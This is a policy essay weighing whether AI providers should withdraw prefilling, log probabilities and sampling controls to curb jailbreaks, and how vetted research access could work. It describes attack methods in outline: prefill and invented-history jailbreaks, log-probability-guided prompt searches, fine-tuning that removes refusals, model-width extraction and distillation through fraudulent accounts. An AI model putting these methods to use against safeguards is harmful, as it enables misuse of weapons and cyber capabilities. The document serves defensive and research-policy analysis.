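Suppose removing these API features cuts the chance of a jailbreak from 60% to 50%, and an attacker with a jailbroken closed model has a 40% chance of success ($C$). The benefit of removal then depends on how good the open model is, because an attacker who fails to jailbreak the closed model can use the open one instead. Removal lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by 3 percentage points if the chance with the open model ($O$) is 10%, but by only half a point if it is 35%.

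The gap between open-weight and closed models is largest just after closed models improve sharply. The UK institute observed some of the biggest gains in its cyber testing in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The gap also seems larger for long, complicated attacks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, although the institute considers the second figure weaker evidence.

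Closed models give attackers only a small advantage on work that open models already do well. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users. A closed model might do this for less, but attackers don't need one. They also face few refusals from open models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

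Closed models' lead over open ones is also temporary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete cyberattacks with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but the UK institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Anthropic had used the five months to give early access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

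It is still unclear how much harm follows when open models catch up. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The disclosures can't show how much harm resulted, because defenders use the same models to search for flaws, and the flaws they find and fix first also count as disclosures.

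## Should a feature be withdrawn from everyone?

Withdrawing a feature from everyone makes sense if dangerous attackers rely on it more than honest users do. For prefilling, the decision depends mainly on how many determined attackers would fail without it, which experiments so far haven't measured. Providers can also offer partial access. Allowing temperatures from 0 to 1, for example, would restore several research methods and, on current evidence, help attackers very little.

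### The argument on LessWrong

People argued about prefilling in public well before Anthropic ended it. In *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, evhub asked what Anthropic should be doing differently. Ted Sanders of OpenAI urged Anthropic to disable prefilling, calling it a known jailbreaking route that no model resisted perfectly. Sanders said OpenAI blocked it for safety even though customers loved the control, and hoped all the major providers would do the same, fearing that if some held out, the rest would eventually give up blocking it. But Sanders was open to the counterargument that prefilling adds little to what other jailbreaks already achieve.

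One commenter disagreed, arguing that other measures would give more protection for the same sacrifice and that companies should prioritize resistance to jailbreaks only as practice for future problems. The commenter accepted that resistance would matter once models could give somewhat more help with biological weapons. A company could then protect its public model and give researchers a "helpful-only" one, which follows instructions without refusing.

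A helpful-only model is useful for measuring dangerous capabilities because refusals don't interfere with the tests. But it can't replace prefilling in most of the tests that depend on prefilling, because it is a different model from the public one. Researchers who want to know whether the public model's refusals hold, or whether it continues after a bad first step, have to test the public model.

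A commenter writing as part of Anthropic gave another reason for allowing the feature: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill." Anthropic's classifiers screen for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The company announced them on 3 February 2025, so the reply probably dates from that month or later.

The reasoning is plausible. A prefill changes how the model begins its reply, but according to the research paper that Willison quotes, the classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as recognisable if the attacker wrote the first five words.

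The evidence was good but incomplete. In a two-month test, participants looked for a single jailbreak that would get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent over 3,000 hours on it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give on most of the questions. But the system they attacked was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The paper reports that an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38% and was about as robust, but its robustness was measured with synthetic tests rather than another long contest.

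Abhinav Pola, another commenter, pointed out that Anthropic's public demonstration seemed to accept only one prefilled turn, while real attackers might fill in hundreds. In a small experiment Pola ran with questions about hazardous biology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 1.5% of the questions after 100 invented exchanges in the API's own format. It refused all of them when the history was plain text with typed speaker labels.

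Pola saw this as a reason to end prefilling, but the experiment relied on invented conversation history. Sanders had explained that OpenAI also allows users to invent complete replies and blocks only unfinished ones. Neither the change Sanders wanted nor the one Anthropic eventually made would have stopped Pola's attack.

Anthropic's classifiers had, if anything, improved by the time it blocked prefilling on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A month earlier, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had reported two kinds of attack that could evade the previous classifiers and described a new version that was more robust, needed much less compute and raised fewer false alarms. So the safety case for keeping prefilling had grown stronger just before Anthropic dropped it. A likelier explanation is that the feature had become less valuable to customers, which fits Anthropic's statement that most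 no longer needed it.

### The case for removal

A block on prefilling stops every attempt, however often an attacker tries, because the API rejects the request before the model processes it. It also costs the provider almost nothing to run. By comparison, the first Constitutional Classifiers practical for everyday use needed about 23% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 refusals per million requests. Those extra refusals can affect any customer, while a block on prefilling affects only customers who use the feature.

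Withdrawing a feature from everyone also means the provider doesn't have to decide whom to trust. If there are exceptions, someone has to check identities and intentions, and Anthropic has found distillers setting up accounts through its education and security research programmes.

Removing a feature can be worthwhile even if some attacks still succeed. Suppose an attacker gets past a model's refusals 60% of the time without prefilling and 90% of the time with it, and gets past a separate classifier 5% of the time. If the two safeguards fail independently, the attacker succeeds 3% of the time without prefilling and 4.5% with it. The classifier provides most of the protection, but removing prefilling still cuts the remaining risk by a third. Many people would accept a fair amount of inconvenience for that reduction when the attacker wants help with biological weapons.

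A jailbreak can also harm the provider. In 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a directive concerning Claude Fable 5, apparently because it believed someone had found a way to jailbreak the model. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement assuring customers that they would keep access to its other models. A company in that position has good reason to block every jailbreak method it can. But the reported technique mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which requires none of the features discussed here.

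### The case against

Attackers who lose prefilling can reword their requests, try many times or switch to an open-weight model. They can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can produce a model that gives detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests. The method worked through closed providers' fine-tuning services as well as on open weights. If a provider blocks prefilling but sells fine-tuning without strong checks, attackers still have a more powerful option.

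Honest users often can't switch to a substitute, though some developers can because they only want a particular format. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that prefilling had vanished without a deprecation period. Older Claude models still accepted prefills, so the change affected people moving to the new ones. ProAndMax wrote a small program that turns each prefill into an instruction telling Claude how to begin. This workaround may be enough for a program that needs machine-readable data, but not for a safety experiment. A model can refuse an instruction to begin with a confession, and even if it obeys, the instruction is now part of what the researcher is testing.

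Some of the people who lose the feature are building safeguards. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users. In one approach, a more trusted model edits a suspicious output, and the original model continues from the edited text. Wang and colleagues report that control methods often rely on prefilling, as do alignment and jailbreak tests.

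Developers use prefilled transcripts in their own safety evaluations, and they can keep doing so after blocking prefilling on the public API. If a company reports that its new model nearly always stops after being placed partway through a bad action, outsiders without prefilling can't check the claim. The company can easily overlook this loss because its own researchers can still run the test.

Ordinary developers also lose useful tools when a feature is withdrawn. The critic whose article O'Reilly republished argues that people often blame models for unreliable behaviour when part of the problem is that the API hides tools for dealing with it, including log probabilities and prefilling. The spread of structured outputs has weakened that argument, but a guaranteed format doesn't show how confident the model is.

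The common standard Sanders hoped for now partly exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic both block prefilling on their newest models. But this standard only makes closed models harder to attack, because providers cannot stop people from prefilling open-weight models they have already downloaded.

### A worked comparison

The benefit of removing a feature is the harm done through it, multiplied by the share of that harm that comes from attackers with no other route. This share probably differs greatly between casual and determined attackers, so it helps to count them separately:

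$$G = M_c u_c + M_d u_d - (R + P)$$

Here $G$ is the yearly net gain from removal. $M_c$ and $M_d$ are the expected yearly harm that casual and determined attackers cause through the feature, and $u_c$ and $u_d$ are the shares of that harm that removal would prevent. $R$ is the research value lost and $P$ is the value lost to other customers.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose casual attackers misuse the feature 2,000 times a year, at an average cost to society of $500 each time, so $M_c$ is $1 million. Suppose withdrawing the feature would stop 60% of this harm. Determined attackers are rarer but more dangerous. If they have a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of using the feature to cause a trillion-dollar disaster, $M_d$ is $50 million. Suppose withdrawal would stop only 2% of that harm, because almost all of these attackers would find another way. It would also eliminate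 research worth $1.5 million and $0.5 million in product value.

Removal would then prevent $0.6 million of harm by casual attackers and $1 million by determined ones, but it would cost $2 million, a net loss of $0.4 million. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range tried | Net gain from removal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of casual harm that would stop | 20% to 100% | −$0.8 million to zero |
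| Share of determined harm that would stop | 0% to 20% | −$1.4 million to +$8.6 million |
| Expected harm by determined attackers | $5 million to $500 million | −$1.3 million to +$8.6 million |
| Research and product value lost | $0.5 million to $6 million | +$1.1 million to −$4.4 million |

Even if every casual attacker gave up, the benefits of removal would only equal its drawbacks. But removal would be worthwhile if the share of determined attackers' harm that it prevented rose from 2% to just over 2.8%. The amount of harm expected from determined attackers matters just as much, because the formula multiplies it by that share. Researchers can't measure the chance of a disaster in an experiment, but they could learn a lot about the share. They could give two groups of skilled testers the same fully protected model, allow only one group to use prefilling, and compare how many testers in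 each group succeed.

The nearest existing figures come from a test by Li and colleagues that added a fixed prefill to a text-only attack. About 6% to 16% of the combined attack's success depended on the prefill on five of the six models, and 48% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These shares are well above the 2.8% threshold, but a determined attacker would try other methods after one text-only attack failed. If three further methods each worked on half of the remaining cases, 16% would fall to 2%, which favours keeping the feature, and 48% would fall to 6%, which favours removing it. The existing evidence therefore doesn't show whether to withdraw the feature, even with every other number fixed.

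Classifiers reduce the harm that attackers can do through the feature. If they stopped 90% of this harm among determined attackers, $M_d$ would fall to $5 million and removing the feature would prevent only $0.1 million of that group's harm. This calculation, which puts numbers on the Anthropic commenter's argument, assumes that the classifiers work as well on prefilled replies as on others, and that the attackers who get past them rely no more on prefilling than the rest.

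Of the losses from withdrawing a feature, the lost research is the hardest to value, because its main benefit may be preventing harm. If outside testers using prefilling found one flaw every ten years that would otherwise have caused $50 million of damage, that alone would be worth $5 million a year. A company that counts only lost sales would leave this out.

### Weaker or monitored versions

#### A limited range of temperatures

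Since the repeated-tries attack by Hughes and colleagues worked less well at temperature zero, a provider worried about jailbreaks could allow temperatures from 0 to 1 and still refuse higher ones. Researchers could again compare prompts without random variation and use near-tied prompts to detect changes to a model. They still couldn't study the variety of outputs at high temperatures.

An attacker could gain a little from trying several sampling settings, as attacks on Llama 2 did. Sampling controls can also interfere with watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's word choices that help to identify its text later. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Many watermarks influence the random draw that selects each word, and there is no draw at temperature zero. A provider that cares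 about this could mark such requests as unwatermarked or limit how many each account can send.

#### Fewer or less exact log probabilities

Cutting the list of log probabilities from twenty tokens to five can hide the compliant first word that a jailbreak search tracks. The attacker then has to find a prompt that gets the word into the top five before the search can begin. Most research on the leading answers is still possible, including work with yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. Hsiao could still run G-Eval on two GPT models that return at most five values. The cut does the most harm to studies of rare outputs, because they need the same unlikely tokens as the attacker.

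Rounding can help too, but a lot depends on which number the provider rounds:

| True probability | Log probability, rounded to a whole number | Probability, rounded to a whole percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −7 | 0% |
| 0.2% | −6 | 0% |
| 65% | 0 | 65% |
| 95% | 0 | 95% |

Rounding the log probabilities would be a poor choice because an attacker could still see that a new wording had doubled the chance of a compliant reply, while a researcher measuring calibration could no longer tell 65% from 95%. Rounding the probabilities instead would preserve most work on calibration and grading, and the attacker would see no progress until the compliant word's probability reached half a percent. However, linguists could not calculate the log probability of any sentence containing a token shown as 0%.

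Random noise is less attractive. Suppose the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each log probability, and someone wants an 80% chance of noticing a difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. The number of requests needed on each side of the comparison is about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With noise of $\sigma$ = 0.5, an attacker could tell that the chance of compliance had doubled ($\delta$ = 0.69) from about eight requests for each wording. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% by counting written replies would take about 23,500 requests for each wording. A researcher checking whether the provider had slightly changed its model ($\delta$ = 0.04) would need about 2,450 requests each time. The noise would therefore slow the attack but make that kind of monitoring impractical. The provider could stop people averaging the noise away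 by giving identical requests identical noise, but attackers could get round this with trivial changes to the wording.

These limits affect only attacks that use log probabilities. Attacks that search using only the model's text output have worked at least as well in most direct comparisons, so the limits may prevent few jailbreaks. That is also a reason not to withdraw log probabilities completely.

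#### Blocking risky combinations

The best precedent for a narrow restriction is the 2024 limit on combining logit bias with log probabilities. It blocked the cheapest way to copy part of a model but left log probabilities available for research.

A provider could treat scoring similarly, accepting a finished text and returning the log probability of each token without generating text or listing alternative tokens. Linguists could compare sentences, and safety researchers could measure how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer. An attacker would get no new text. Withholding alternatives is essential because someone who saw the most likely next token could add it to the text and repeat the request, getting a 500-token answer in 500 steps.

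The scores would still help an attacker compare prompts. Competitors could also use them, by having their own model write answers and training it to prefer those to which the closed model gave the highest probability. A limit on volume would deter this but also rule out the largest research projects. Scoring is also only a partial replacement for prefilling, since it can't show what a model would do next.

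Another option is to allow a prefilled answer only after the model has done its own reasoning. This would prevent attackers from skipping the reasoning stage, which the most successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b did. Researchers could still supply the opening words of the answer, but they could not choose or edit the reasoning, so experiments on individual reasoning steps would remain impossible.

#### Classifiers on prefilled requests

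A provider can allow prefilling and use classifiers to block dangerous results. This mainly helps against misuse in the fields the classifiers cover. Most research on hidden objectives, inserted preferences and office sabotage could continue, because its transcripts contain no weapons instructions. Tests of refusals in the covered fields would be harder to interpret, since a classifier might stop the reply before the model could refuse. The API could reduce this problem by reporting which safeguard had acted.

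Some newer classifiers, such as the "internal probe" classifiers Anthropic describes, look for signs of harmful content in activations the model has already computed, rather than only in its text. They may work particularly well against prefilling. The model in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* still represented a request as harmful when a prefill made it comply. If other models do the same, a probe could detect the attack after the model's own refusal had failed. Attackers could still use prefilling for fraud, harassment and anything else the classifiers were not trained to recognise.

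#### Limits on accounts

Daily limits work best against attacks that need many requests. Suppose each account could make 100 requests a day that use log probabilities or prefilling. Checking a model for changes once an hour would use 24 of those, and scoring 1,000 test queries would take ten days. The audit by Liao and colleagues, with 1.4 million scores, would take about 38 years.

A prefilling attack may need only one request, so the limit would hardly affect it. The limit also wouldn't do much to stop organised distillation. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found could together still send 2.4 million requests a day. At that rate, they would take about a week to reach the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported.

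A waiting period for new accounts is more promising against distillers, because they have to replace the accounts they lose. A month's wait would inconvenience a researcher planning a six-month study, but much less than a distiller whose accounts last only a few weeks. Anthropic has already used account age to decide who can edit conversations on some models. In the same LessWrong thread, a commenter suggested that providers share lists of known bad actors, which would make it harder for someone banned by one company to start again at another.

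## How would access for vetted researchers work?

A provider could turn on log probabilities, prefilling or sampling controls for approved accounts and leave them off for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic check applicants before awarding research credits or access to restricted models, so some of the vetting process already exists. But their programmes mostly provide credits and accounts, which don't change what the API returns. The EU's code of practice comes closer because it calls for access to raw model outputs, though only for people who test models for the most serious risks.

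### From structured access to research APIs

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option between publishing a model and withholding it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Laboratories that make DNA to order do something similar when they screen each order before filling it.

Some limits restrict who may use the model and for what, and others stop users from retraining or copying it. A developer can build a limit into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used to diagnose patients can turn away applicants who plan to do that, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Vetted access to log probabilities would be a procedural limit, since the model stays the same for everyone.

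Shevlane suggested two ways to let outsiders study a private model. A researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could get deeper access on condition that they share nothing that would help someone copy the model. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes this second option as a special login for researchers.

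To find out which features researchers need, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied only in-house models. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open-source models and five used an API. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on.

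People who evaluate models could do much of their work by sending prompts and reading replies, while interpretability researchers needed to inspect and change the model's internals. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" that return logits, let researchers choose and adjust the sampling method, allow fine-tuning, and keep old models available after releasing new ones. They wanted these features at least for sufficiently trusted researchers with sufficiently relevant projects. They left out weights and activations, which they considered too sensitive to share while the methods that use them were still immature. Their list of access types doesn't include prefilling, perhaps because Claude still accepted it in 2023.

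Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the stronger argument that an auditor who sees only outputs can easily miss rare failures, can't test the model separately from the filters around it, and can't rely on the model's own account of why it made a decision. However, this is mainly an argument for white-box access. In their comparison of auditing techniques, access to token probabilities allows only one more technique, attacks guided by those probabilities. The other techniques they add to black-box testing require gradients, activations, fine-tuning or inside information about how the company built the model. The comparison doesn't cover calibration or checks for unannounced model changes, so it understates how useful log probabilities are to researchers in general.

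*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what auditors can do with black-box access. It calls such access the minimum for an informative audit and points out that it is less risky than deeper access and works on any type of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum may not be enough for every audit, but it leaves open which audits need more.

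### Three levels for evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for these evaluations, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Ordinary queries, the model's reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a "helpful-only" version, safety classifiers on or off | Log probabilities, changes to the sampling method, fine-tuning, classifier responses | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to classifiers |
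| Information | System prompt, general facts about training data, details of safeguards | Sampling settings used in the product, detailed evaluation methods | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

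The order of the levels reflects how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see, not how dangerous the access is. A helpful-only model will answer questions about weapons without refusing, yet it is at level 1, below log probabilities. Prefilling doesn't appear at any level. Charnock and colleagues describe their list of access types as a menu and say that companies needn't give the same level of access in every respect. If a company instead required researchers to qualify for the levels in order, it would have to vet a linguist for a model without refusals before letting them see log probabilities.

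They call level 2 the current state of the art, partly because OpenAI offered log probabilities in 2023. Log probabilities were an ordinary API feature then, but three years later they count as advanced access for professional evaluators.

#### Benefits and risks

The main benefit of deeper access is that evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities. They may also raise fewer false alarms. Governments and customers have more reason to trust a company's safety claims if outsiders have checked them. Log probabilities are especially useful when time is short, because evaluators can get a precise result from fewer samples. Sampling controls help evaluators interpret and verify the results companies report.

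Among the risks of access, Charnock and colleagues cite the attack that used log probabilities to work out a model's width. They also worry that an evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, leak a method for getting past the safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

#### Safeguards from other industries

Companies in other fields manage similar risks when they let inspectors and auditors in. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and a log of who connected and what they did. Confidentiality agreements and engagement letters would set out the evaluator's duties. For work on the company's premises, they also suggest personnel screening, escorts and document rooms. They recommend appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation so that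 it disrupts other work less.

Casper and colleagues point to two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person. Financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts, professional standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

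Charnock and colleagues conclude that level 2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. That seems right for the evaluators they have in mind, who test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release and under contract, but they are a much smaller group than researchers at large. Suppose a company spends 20 hours of staff time a year on each outside party. That comes to 300 hours for 15 evaluation teams, but 40,000 hours, or about 20 full-time jobs, for 2,000 university researchers. A programme for ordinary researchers would need a quicker check, which would be acceptable if the programme offered fewer dangerous features.

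### What the EU Code and AEF-1 ask for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

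Companies that sign the code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a new model before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and agree to protect confidential information. The company gives them adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)", the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

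The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treat this as the usual minimum, although outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After release, companies also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and promise not to retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except for exceptional reasons such as a serious increase in risk.

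The logits clause covers log probabilities, since anyone with the full set of logits can calculate them. But the clause is part of the rules for formal evaluations, applies only "as appropriate", and isn't repeated in the rules for access after release. Charnock and colleagues therefore read level 1, which doesn't include log probabilities, as the minimum the code requires. Neither set of rules lists prefilling or sampling controls.

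Evaluators might try to claim access to prefilling under another rule, which requires tests to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. This argument depends on attackers being able to prefill too, so it becomes much weaker once a provider blocks the feature on its public API.

The code also limits this access to assessing systemic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A study of whether a model can recognise grammatical English would not qualify. The drafting chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first chance to widen the rules would come in mid-2027.

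AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for external evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should get enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The standard also recommends sharing system prompts, training information, earlier test results and known weaknesses where relevant, and giving evaluators fine-tuning access if customers have it. An evaluator hired to measure calibration could reasonably argue that "enough" includes log probabilities. But Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each kind of access is needed, so the evaluator would have to negotiate.

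### What existing programmes grant

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers access to advanced AI or computing. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of them in September 2026.

| Programme | What it grants | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 1 year |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | User accounts | Not stated |
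| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | Not stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | User accounts | 1 year |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | Not stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | A mixture | 1 year, or about 6 months for high-risk access |

Credits help a researcher who has to replace one log probability with thousands of sampled replies, but they don't give the researcher any new kind of output, such as the log probability of a sentence that the API doesn't score.

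The life sciences programme is closer to vetted access because it verifies organisations and gives them specialised access. It also bases the length of approval on the risk. By contrast, approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted model, but verification doesn't restore prefilling.

Government testers have received more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as classifier scores and documented weaknesses. Enabling log probabilities for a few hundred approved accounts would take some engineering, but Anthropic already treats ordinary accounts differently depending on how old the accounts are.

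### Design choices

#### Who decides

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) compare three options for who sets access rules. Developers can act quickly, but nobody checks their decisions. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that companies run their own access programmes and that policymakers create one with an independent mediator.

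Bucknall and Trager suggest an independent board that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each project. This could work well if the provider kept a limited right to object. The provider knows best whether a feature would expose its model to copying, but it shouldn't be the sole judge of a study that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which developers can challenge particular requests from auditors and someone else settles the dispute.

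#### Whom or what to approve

Approving institutions is efficient, because a university can vouch for its staff and discipline them if they break the rules, but it shuts out independent researchers. Five of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study accept only certain types of institution. Approving individuals is fairer to independent researchers but requires more checks. Approving projects lets the provider grant only the features each project needs, which is what Bucknall and Trager mean by minimal sufficient access. A programme could combine these approaches by verifying each researcher once and asking for a short application whenever they need a new feature.

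Toh and Jain would instead base the conditions mainly on how capable and risky the model is. Every user of a frontier model would then fall under the strictest tier, which requires full logging and limits access to vetted organisations. That makes sense for a model that could help with a cyberattack, but it seems excessive for someone who wants to know the probability that the same model assigns to a sentence about keys and cabinets.

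#### Which features, under what conditions

The conditions could instead depend on the feature. The evidence on attacks and model copying suggests something like this:

| Feature | Main risk | Reasonable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature between 0 and 1 | Slightly easier jailbreaks, missing watermarks | Registration at most |
| Scoring a supplied text | Distillation, help with comparing attack prompts | Verified identity and a cap on requests |
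| Top-k log probabilities | The same, plus theft of the last layer if combined with logit bias | The same, with logit bias blocked |
| Prefilling the answer | Harmful text from a single request | Approved project, with classifiers left on unless the project needs them off |
| Editing hidden reasoning | Exposure of reasoning that competitors want to copy | Experiments run by the provider or on its premises |

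*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a more formal version of this exercise, an "Access–Risk Matrix" for assessing and reducing the security risks of third-party access. The framework covers independent researchers as well as evaluation companies, but not regulators or open-source models (RUSI, 2026).

#### Logs and time limits

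A provider will want records of how researchers use risky features, in case someone misuses them. But a provider with a full record of a researcher's prompts can also see what an unpublished study is about, and perhaps which weakness it will expose. The EU code bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of formal external evaluations without the evaluators' express permission. As a compromise, the provider could log only the account, the time, the features used and the number of requests, while an independent body held the encrypted text and opened it only if it suspected abuse.

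RUSI recommends time-limited access, which is easy to manage with accounts that expire automatically. Twenty business days may be enough for an evaluation team with its tests ready. But a university study can easily take a year, and the researchers may need the same model again months later if a journal's reviewers ask for another experiment. Renewable access would suit them better than one long period, if the company still runs the model.

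#### The right to publish

Some confidentiality is hard to avoid. Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who see sensitive details of a model may not be able to publish everything they find. But the restriction can be narrow. For example, OpenAI asked the team that had copied part of its models to withhold only two model widths.

A good agreement would list in advance the kinds of facts that a researcher must withhold, such as a model's width, without restricting the researcher's conclusions. The EU code's 30-business-day limit would be a sensible maximum for any delay. Mozilla also recommends safe harbour policies, which protect researchers who act in good faith, and clear rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

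### A worked case

Suppose a university linguistics group wants to repeat Hu and Levy's comparison of questions and probabilities on a current model. The group chooses Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose reasoning users can switch off, and prepares 2,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

It needs a score for each of the 4,000 sentences. It also wants to ask Claude whether each sentence is good English and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which takes another 8,000 scores. At 50 tokens each, the 12,000 requests would use 600,000 tokens, which would cost $2.40 even at Claude Opus 5.5's input price of $4 per million.

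Money is therefore not the obstacle, so research credits wouldn't help. The EU code doesn't help either, because it covers systemic risks and not grammar. An open-weight model could show whether the method works, but the group's question is about Sonnet 5.5. The group would need a programme that gives it access to one feature, scoring a supplied text, for one project.

#### Getting approval

The group could submit a short application with the list of sentences, the reason an open-weight model won't do, and the names of the people who will use the account. A reviewer could quickly see that the sentences contain nothing dangerous. The group would also ask for a cap of 20,000 requests, which leaves room for mistakes and repeats.

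The reviewer might still worry about theft. Suppose the model's width is 8,192. To find that number by the method described earlier, an attacker would need the log probabilities of slightly more than 8,192 different next tokens after each of slightly more than 8,192 prompts, or about 67 million values. Each request adds roughly one useful value, because a score covers only the tokens that the user supplied. The group's whole allowance would therefore provide about 0.03% of the values needed. The cap also rules out distillation on anything like the scale that Anthropic has reported.

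The university may take longer to approve the access than the provider. Lavinda describes a US university that required a review even for free AI tools. A researcher there had won a 25-seat Claude workspace and asked whether the team could use it, but had received no substantive answer 18 days later. The linguists should therefore apply to their university first, or ask the provider to start the access period only when they first use the account.

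#### Running the experiment

Because the group knows all its sentences in advance, it doesn't need a live connection. It could use Shevlane's first arrangement and send Anthropic a script and the list of sentences. Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers develop their tests on a mock version of the model before the company runs them on the real one. An ordinary open-weight model would be enough to find bugs. The script would have to specify whether the server adds the usual chat markers around each sentence, since these change the probabilities.

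The drawback is that the group would have to trust the numbers it got back, though it could check some of them through the public API. If the results gave "Yes" a probability of 0.30 for one question, about 300 of 1,000 ordinary one-word replies should be "Yes", give or take 15. Claude's fixed top-p of 0.99 could raise the expected number to at most about 303. A few dozen such checks would probably reveal whether Anthropic had used the wrong model or prompt format, but they couldn't confirm the very small probabilities.

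This arrangement wouldn't work for a team studying jailbreaks, because each prompt might depend on the model's last reply. The team would need a live account with closer supervision.

#### Publishing the results

The linguists would want to publish every sentence with its score, so that others could reanalyse the data. Twelve thousand scores reveal very little about how Anthropic built the model, so the agreement could allow this from the start. Anthropic would have up to 30 business days to read the paper and point out errors, but could not veto the conclusions. The group would also ask for permission to rerun the script if reviewers wanted more sentences. It would ask for notice before Anthropic retired Sonnet 5.5, because nobody could repeat the measurements afterwards.

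## What are the objections to vetted access, and can they be met?

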